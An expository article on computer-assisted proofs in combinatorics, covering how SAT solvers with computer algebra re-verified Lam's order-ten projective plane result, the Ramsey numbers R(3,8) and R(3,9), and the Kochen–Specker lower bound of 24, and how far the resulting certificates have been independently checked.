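
| Case | Lam's group | MathCheck | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7,397 | 7,059 | −338 |
| 12 | 10,966 | 10,635 | −331 |
| 16 | 5,958 | 8,040 | +2,082 |
| 23 | 8,033 | 7,971 | −62 |
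| 39 | 1,010 | 505 | −505 |
| 56 | 1,554 | 794 | −760 |
| 58 | 4,329 | 4,188 | −141 |
| 66 | 662 | 168 | −494 |

In seven of the eight cases, Lam's group had too many A2s. The extras are probably copies that their program failed to remove; in case 39 the older figure is exactly double the new one. Copies would have made the search slower but would not have caused it to miss a plane. Case 16 is more worrying because, unless the published figure is itself a mistake, the 1989 search omitted 2,082 A2s that might have led to a plane. Roy published only a total, and Bright and colleagues report that it matches neither of the others. The old programs are gone, so nobody can find out what went wrong.

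The second discrepancy concerns weight 15, where each of the first six lines contains five of the codeword's 15 points and six other points, which gives six groups of six columns. Roy's program tried to fill in these groups and reported that it was impossible to fill in even the first four. Bright and colleagues, with Roy as a co-author, found ways of filling in all six. Together with the first 15 columns, this makes a partial plane with 111 rows and 51 columns, which Roy's result implied could not exist. They concluded that Roy's program probably had a bug.

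They also traced an error in a 2010 search by Casiello, Indaco and Nagy, who had reported that no partial plane with 39 rows and 75 columns exists. MathCheck found one with 45 rows. One of the tests in the 2010 program used wrong indices, and the corrected program also found that 51 rows are impossible.

The errors didn't change the conclusion. The partial planes don't extend to a complete one, and the solver ruled out all 8,040 A2s in case 16 along with the rest. But the errors are a good reason to have redone the work. A search that skipped cases would also have found no plane, so Roy's agreement with Lam was weaker evidence than it appeared. The mistakes were found only because MathCheck compared intermediate results.

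### What the proof still takes on trust

Bright and colleagues don't call their result a formal proof. It depends on Carter's theorem about which codewords must occur and on further hand arguments about the shape of the blocks, none of which a computer has checked. It also depends on the Python scripts that write the formulas. These scripts can add clauses that skip a matrix because it leads back to one of the 66 starting blocks already dealt with, and a proof checker takes such clauses as given.

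The size of the certificates also makes them hard to check. Readers can download those for weights 15 and 16 and for the A1 and A2 steps from MathCheck, but not the full 110 TiB. To check the main step, they have to regenerate the certificates by running the scripts.

In *Finite projective planes of order 10*, an October 2023 post on a forum for Lean users, Ludwig (2023) asked whether anyone had gone further. Lean is a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. Its mathematical library defined projective planes but had no finite examples, and one person replied that Lean couldn't handle anything that needs a SAT solver.

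That is no longer so. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, presents a tool that checks a certificate while the solver is still producing it and turns the result into a Lean theorem, without storing the certificate. Szeider used it on 174 TB of certificates for the empty-hexagon problem in geometry. The certificates for Lam's problem are smaller, at 110 TiB (about 121 TB). The length of the hand arguments may not be much of an obstacle either. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that AI agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. Even so, nobody appears to have published a formal proof for order ten, and in August 2026 Bright still described verifying the encodings in Lean as a hope.

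### Two Ramsey numbers

MathCheck's developers have since redone two other old computations to produce certificates. The Ramsey number R(p, q) is the smallest n for which every graph with n vertices contains either p vertices all joined to one another or q vertices with no edges between them. For example, R(3, 3) is 6, because a pentagon contains neither three mutually joined vertices nor three mutually unjoined ones, but every graph with six vertices contains at least one of these. Mathematicians know only nine values beyond the trivial ones. Grinstead and Roberts showed in 1982 that R(3, 9) = 36, and McKay and Zhang showed in 1992 that R(3, 8) = 28. Both results relied on computer searches that produced no certificates for others to check.

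Li, Duggan and colleagues (2025), in *Verified Certificates via SAT and Computer Algebra Systems*, produced certificates for both. The encoding for R(3, 8) follows the definition closely, with a variable for each of the 378 possible edges between 28 vertices. For every three vertices, a clause forbids having all three edges between them, and for every eight vertices, a clause requires at least one edge. Further clauses limit how many edges each vertex can have and put the vertices in a partial order to reduce symmetry.

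During the search, algebra code uses orderly generation to block isomorphic graphs, which MathCheck also did for Kochen–Specker sets. Swapping edges and non-edges turns the problem into R(8, 3), which has the same answer, and the solver handled this version about six times faster. A single run took 18.5 hours, while the same solver without the algebra code had not finished after seven days.

R(3, 9) was too hard to attack directly, so Li and colleagues used a lemma that Graver and Yackel published in 1968, which reduces the question from 36 vertices to 27. Its proof is short. Suppose a graph with 36 vertices has no triangle and no nine mutually unjoined vertices. The neighbours of any vertex are mutually unjoined, or there would be a triangle, so there are at most eight of them. The vertices not joined to it contain no triangle and no eight mutually unjoined vertices, so there are at most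 27 of them, because R(3, 8) = 28. These two groups make up the other 35 vertices, so both must be as large as possible. Every vertex therefore has eight neighbours, and the graph has 36 × 8 / 2 = 144 edges. Removing one vertex and its eight neighbours removes 64 edges and leaves a graph with 27 vertices and 80 edges. The solver had to show only that no graph of this size avoids both triangles and eight mutually unjoined vertices.

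Splitting R(8, 3) gave 41 cubes and 5.8 GiB of certificates, which took about six hours of processor time to check. R(9, 3) gave 2,486 cubes and 289 GiB, which took about five and a half days. The proof checker, a modified version of DRAT-trim, accepted specially marked clauses from the algebra code without checking them. A separate Python script verified each of these clauses by applying the permutation supplied with it. The researchers also checked that the cubes covered the whole search.

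These certificates establish the upper bounds by showing that no such graphs exist. Each lower bound needs only an example. The solver found a suitable graph with 27 vertices in under five minutes, and mathematicians already knew of one with 35. As with Lam's problem, nobody had formally verified the encodings, and Li and colleagues don't claim a formal proof. Less has to be taken on trust here, because most of the clauses restate the definition of a Ramsey number and the one lemma is short. Szeider has formally proved a smaller value, R(4, 4) = 18, with a Lean theorem that covers both the encoding and the search.

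## How was it proved that a Kochen–Specker set needs at least 24 vectors, and how much of the proof can be checked?

A Kochen–Specker set is a finite set of vectors in three-dimensional space that can't be coloured with 0s and 1s under two rules. Two vectors at right angles can't both be 1, and three vectors at right angles to one another can't all be 0, so every such triple contains exactly one 1. Vectors on the same line through the origin count as the same vector. The three coordinate axes alone can be coloured by making any one of them 1 and the other two 0. But a vector can belong to several triples, so its colour in one triple restricts the colours in the others, and in a Kochen–Specker set no colouring satisfies both rules everywhere.

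The rules come from quantum mechanics. A physicist can measure the square of a spin-1 particle's spin in three perpendicular directions at once, and always gets 0 in one direction and 1 in the other two. If each result existed before the measurement and did not depend on which other directions the physicist chose, we could colour every direction in space according to the rules by giving colour 1 to those with result 0. This is impossible because no colouring of a Kochen–Specker set follows the rules. The theorem still allows results that exist in advance but depend on what else the physicist measures.

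Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker's original set, published in 1967, had 117 vectors. Around 1990 John Conway and Kochen found one with 31, which is still the smallest known. The size of the known sets has hindered laboratory tests of the theorem, and Conway used public lectures to encourage the search for smaller ones.

The lower bounds have come from computer searches. Arends, Ouaknine and Wampler showed that a Kochen–Specker set needs at least 18 vectors, and Uijlen and Westerbaan raised the bound to 22 in 2016. MathCheck's developers raised it to 23 in 2022. Two groups then independently reached 24: Li, Bright and Ganesh (2023), in *A SAT Solver + Computer Algebra Attack on the Minimum Kochen-Specker Problem*, and Kirchweger, Peitl and Szeider (2023), in *Co-Certificate Learning with SAT Modulo Symmetries*. These bounds apply to the original definition. Some physicists also require every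 orthogonal pair to belong to a complete triple within the set, which increases the size of Conway and Kochen's set from 31 vectors to 51.

### From vectors to graphs

Both groups turned the problem into one about graphs, with a vertex for each vector and an edge between any two at right angles. A colouring is invalid if an edge joins two 1s or a triangle has three 0s. A Kochen–Specker set with n vectors exists exactly when some graph with n vertices has no valid colouring and n different directions can realise it. The proof therefore first lists the graphs that have no valid colouring, then shows that vectors can't realise any of them.

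The smallest graph that vectors can't realise is the 4-cycle, a square with corners a, b, c and d. Both b and d must be perpendicular to a and c. If a is (1, 0, 0) and c is (1, 1, 0), the only direction perpendicular to both is (0, 0, 1), so b and d would have to be the same vector. The same happens for any two different directions a and c. The search can therefore skip every graph that contains a 4-cycle.

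In a smallest possible set, every vertex must also be in a triangle and have at least three neighbours. Removing any vector from such a set leaves a set that has a valid colouring. If the removed vector were in no triangle, it could be added back with the colour 0 without breaking a rule. If it had only two neighbours, it could be added back as 1 when both were 0, and as 0 otherwise. In either case the full set would have a valid colouring, which a Kochen–Specker set cannot have.

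A graph with 23 vertices has 253 possible edges and 1,771 possible triangles, each with its own variable. The three conditions are easy to write as clauses, but the absence of a valid colouring has to be stated for all 2²³ colourings. Li and colleagues used one clause per colouring. For example, in a graph with five vertices, the clause for the colouring that makes vertices 1 and 2 1s and vertices 3, 4 and 5 0s requires an edge between 1 and 2 or a triangle on 3, 4 and 5. They left out about half of the clauses, those for colourings with many 1s, because such colourings seldom obey the rules. This is safe because omitting a clause can only let extra graphs through.

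Kirchweger and colleagues started with none of these clauses. Whenever their solver produced a graph, a separate routine looked for a valid colouring. If it found one, the solver added the clause that rules out that colouring. One colouring often works for thousands of graphs. For example, 832 colourings were enough to eliminate all 6,050,114 graphs with 18 vertices that met the other conditions.

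### Orderly generation

A graph with 23 vertices can have up to 23! labellings, about 2.6 × 10²², and a plain SAT solver treats them as different graphs. MathCheck keeps only one labelling of each graph by using orderly generation, which Read and Faradžev introduced independently in 1978. It represents a graph by a matrix with a 1 for each edge, and reads the entries above the diagonal column by column to get a string of 0s and 1s. The matrix is canonical if no relabelling of the vertices produces a smaller string.

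For a graph with three vertices and one edge, the string is 100, 010 or 001, depending on which two vertices the edge joins. Only 001 is canonical. With two edges, only 011 is canonical. The strings 000 and 111 are also canonical, so four of the eight strings are canonical in total.

The string for the first few vertices is the beginning of the string for the whole graph. If relabelling those vertices made the beginning smaller, the whole string would become smaller too, so a canonical matrix can't have a non-canonical block in its top left corner. The algebra code can therefore test a block as soon as the solver has set every edge within it. If the block is not canonical, a blocking clause excludes it and every larger graph that starts with it. Blocking the four non-canonical strings on the first three vertices removes half of all labelled graphs, however many vertices they have.

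In Lam's problem, MathCheck removed copies by keeping a list of the matrices it had already found. Orderly generation needs no list, because the program can decide whether to keep a matrix by examining that matrix alone. Hundreds of processors can therefore work on separate parts of the search without sharing data.

### From graphs back to vectors

MathCheck's algebra code also looks for 17 small graphs, with 10 to 12 vertices, that vectors can't realise. The solver blocks any graph that contains one of them. According to Li and colleagues, this left one candidate with 22 vertices and 41 with 23. Kirchweger and colleagues did this filtering after their search, so they collected 88,282 candidates with 22 vertices and 3,747,950 with 23. All but two contained a known unrealisable graph with at most 14 vertices.

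Testing a candidate means solving equations. Rotating the whole set doesn't change any angles, so two perpendicular vectors can be set to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A vertex joined to two known vectors must be their cross product, the one direction perpendicular to both. Repeating this step expresses most of the vectors in terms of a few unknown numbers. Each edge not yet used gives an equation, and further conditions prevent two vectors from sharing a direction. Both groups gave these systems to Z3, a general solver for logical and arithmetic constraints, which found that none had a solution. Li and colleagues repeated the test with complex numbers and concluded that 24 is a lower bound for complex vectors too.

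### Running times

Li and colleagues compared four methods. "Algebra alone" is the graph generator nauty, set up as Uijlen and Westerbaan had used it, and "SAT alone" is MapleSAT. Times are in processor hours.

| Vertices | MathCheck | SAT Modulo Symmetries | Algebra alone | SAT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 158 | 195 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 1.7 | over 200 | over 200 |
| 21 | 32 | 26 | over 200 | over 200 |
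| 22 | 932 | 628 | – | – |
| 23 | 12,116 | 11,922 | – | – |

At 19 vertices, the combination was already about a thousand times faster than either program alone. SAT Modulo Symmetries, the method of Kirchweger and colleagues, was faster throughout, and it can reject a graph before a whole block is complete. Li and colleagues attribute part of the gap to MathCheck producing certificates during these runs, which SAT Modulo Symmetries did not do. The 2% difference at 23 vertices means little because the two groups used different computers.

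Kirchweger and colleagues describe their method as orders of magnitude faster than MathCheck's 2022 version, which took 5.26 years of processor time for 22 vertices. MathCheck's later version took 39 days.

### Why the bound is still 24

Each additional vertex makes the search much longer. Kirchweger and colleagues estimated that the search for 24 vertices would take 125 years of processor time, about 90 times as long as for 23. Proving that Conway and Kochen's set is the smallest would require excluding every size from 24 to 30.

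The test for canonical matrices also becomes slow as the graphs grow. In *SAT + NAUTY*, Li, Bright and colleagues (2026) timed it on graphs resembling those in the search, and the average rose from 32 milliseconds at 15 vertices to 3.8 minutes at 26. Nauty finds a canonical labelling far more quickly, but orderly generation needs every canonical graph to begin with a canonical block, and nauty's labelling doesn't guarantee this. They therefore used nauty only to choose which vertex comes last, removed that vertex, and repeated the process on the rest. This test took about 27 milliseconds at every size they tried.

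Li and colleagues used it for a narrower search, for Kochen–Specker sets with up to 33 vectors that contain a particular set of 25. The 25 are built from the 13 directions with coordinates 0, 1 and −1, which all the small known Kochen–Specker sets contain. These 13 form the smallest set that reveals the quantum conflict in every state of the particle, although they have a valid colouring. The set grows by repeatedly adding the direction perpendicular to two existing ones, and *SAT + NAUTY* stops at 25. The search found only one Kochen–Specker set, a 33-vector set already known from the work of Kurt Schütte. Conway and Kochen's set doesn't contain all 25, so this search doesn't change the general bound.

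Trandafir and Cabello (2025), in *Two fundamental solutions to the rigid Kochen-Specker set problem*, came closer to proving that 31 is the minimum. They considered rigid sets, whose right angles determine the vectors up to rotation. Under an assumption about how the other vectors attach to the 13 vectors, they found no rigid Kochen–Specker set of 30 or fewer vectors that contains the 13. They acknowledge that the smallest set might not contain the 13. Kernaghan (2026), in *The Algebraic Landscape of Kochen-Specker Sets in Dimension Three*, still gives 24 as the general lower bound and leaves open a special case in which a set of fewer than 31 vectors might exist.

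### Certificates for the search

Li and colleagues claim that a reader of their proof need not trust the SAT solver or the algebra system, and "only needs to trust the correctness of the proof verifier". In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Li, Bright and Ganesh add that the formula must also encode the problem correctly.

The DRAT certificates take up 6.1 TiB for 22 vertices and 40.3 TiB for 23. MathCheck split any subproblem whose certificate exceeded 7 GiB, so that each certificate could be checked on a machine with 4 GiB of memory. Kirchweger and colleagues produced certificates for only 5% of their subproblems with 23 vertices.

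As in the Ramsey computations, MathCheck marks the clauses from the algebra code, and a separate script verifies them. For a clause that blocks a non-canonical matrix, the script applies the recorded vertex permutation and checks whether the string gets smaller. In the three-vertex example, the permutation for the blocked string 100 could exchange vertices 1 and 3. The edge between 1 and 2 then becomes an edge between 2 and 3, and the string becomes 001.

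This check is enough to show that blocking these matrices never removes all the labellings of a graph. Every blocked matrix has a relabelling with a smaller string, so the labelling with the smallest string is never blocked for this reason.

Other marked clauses exclude graphs that contain one of the 17 unrealisable graphs. For these clauses, the permutation shows where the unrealisable graph is in the larger one. A third kind of marked clause excludes each candidate once the solver has found it, so that the search can continue.

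The script can confirm that a blocked graph contains one of the 17 small graphs, but it can't confirm that no vectors realise that small graph. Z3 established that, and it also rejected the final candidates. Kirchweger and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023 that Z3 produced no checkable proofs for equations of this kind. The claim that a reader need trust only the proof verifier therefore holds for the search, if the encoding is right, but not for the bound of 24, which also depends on Z3.

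### The 2026 audit

In *Machine-Checked Certificates for the Geometric Half of the Minimum Kochen-Specker Bound*, Siddique and Mian (2026) set out to replace Z3's results with proofs. MathCheck's published files list far more than 17 unrealisable graphs because they include duplicates and graphs with superfluous vertices. Siddique and Mian produced certificates for all 173 distinct graphs in these files and for seven 13-vertex graphs from Uijlen and Westerbaan's work, 180 graphs in total.

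A certificate of this kind places the first vectors on the axes, builds others as cross products, and then divides the remaining possibilities into cases. For one graph with ten vertices, the equations reduce to

p⁴q(p²r² + q² + 2r²u²) = 0,

where p, q, r and u are unknown real numbers. One of the factors must be zero. If p is zero, a vector is parallel to one of the vectors already on the axes. If q is zero, two other vertices share a direction. If the bracket is zero, each of its terms must be zero, because squares of real numbers are never negative, so q is zero again. Every case puts two vertices in the same direction, which the definition forbids.

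The argument about the bracket fails for complex numbers because their squares can cancel, as in 1² + i² = 0. The certificates therefore support the bound for real vectors but not MathCheck's additional claim about complex ones.

Two programs, one in Python and one in Lean, check the certificates using exact fractions. Siddique and Mian proved that the Lean program accepts a certificate only if no set of different real directions realises the graph. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, then confirmed each of the 180 results, taking half a second to two seconds per graph. Both programs also rejected 115 certificates that the researchers had deliberately damaged.

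Siddique and Mian repeated the filtering on MathCheck's published files and found one final candidate with 22 vertices, as reported, but 43 with 23 vertices instead of 41. Forty-one of the 43 contain one of the seven certified 13-vertex graphs, which may explain the published number. The 22-vertex candidate also contains one. The certificates therefore rule out 42 of the 44 candidates, but ruling out the other two still depends on Z3.

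They conclude that the miscount doesn't threaten the bound. This seems right, since the two remaining candidates are the pair that MathCheck's log lists as sent to Z3. The independent search by Kirchweger and colleagues is less reassuring here than elsewhere, because it also relied on Z3 for its last two graphs. Kirchweger and colleagues found that both graphs contain the same 15-vertex graph, which Z3 also rejects. If these are the same two graphs that MathCheck sent to Z3, one more certificate, for the 15-vertex graph, could rule out both.

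Before filtering, the published files contain 88,282 candidates with 22 vertices, exactly the number Kirchweger and colleagues found. For 23 vertices, they contain 5,160,001, while Kirchweger and colleagues found 3,747,950. The larger number may include relabelled copies of the same graph, which would be harmless, like most of the surplus cases in Lam's problem. Missing candidates is a more serious error. Uijlen and Westerbaan's older search missed four candidates with 20 vertices that MathCheck found, though vectors can't realise any of them.

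### The layers still unverified

Lean has not yet checked the rest of the argument as a whole. The conditions on a smallest set were proved by hand, as was the claim that the clauses express them correctly. Siddique and Mian found that the script that writes the formulas omits one condition described in its documentation, and that the paper and the code differ slightly in which colourings they leave out. Omitting a condition or a colouring clause can only add candidates.

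The permutations recorded for the canonical matrices are available, but neither the script that applied them nor the program that generated them has been proved correct. DRAT-trim, which checked the rest of the certificates, is also unverified.

Siddique and Mian plan to verify the older bound of 22 from start to finish before attempting 24. The certificates for 22 and 23 vertices together total about 51 TB, too much for Lean's kernel to process directly, so they propose a checker that reads the files as a stream and is proved correct in Lean. Size alone should not prevent this, since Szeider's streaming tool has already handled 174 TB for another problem. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published certificates for the last two candidates, and MathCheck's developers do not appear to have published a reply to the audit.
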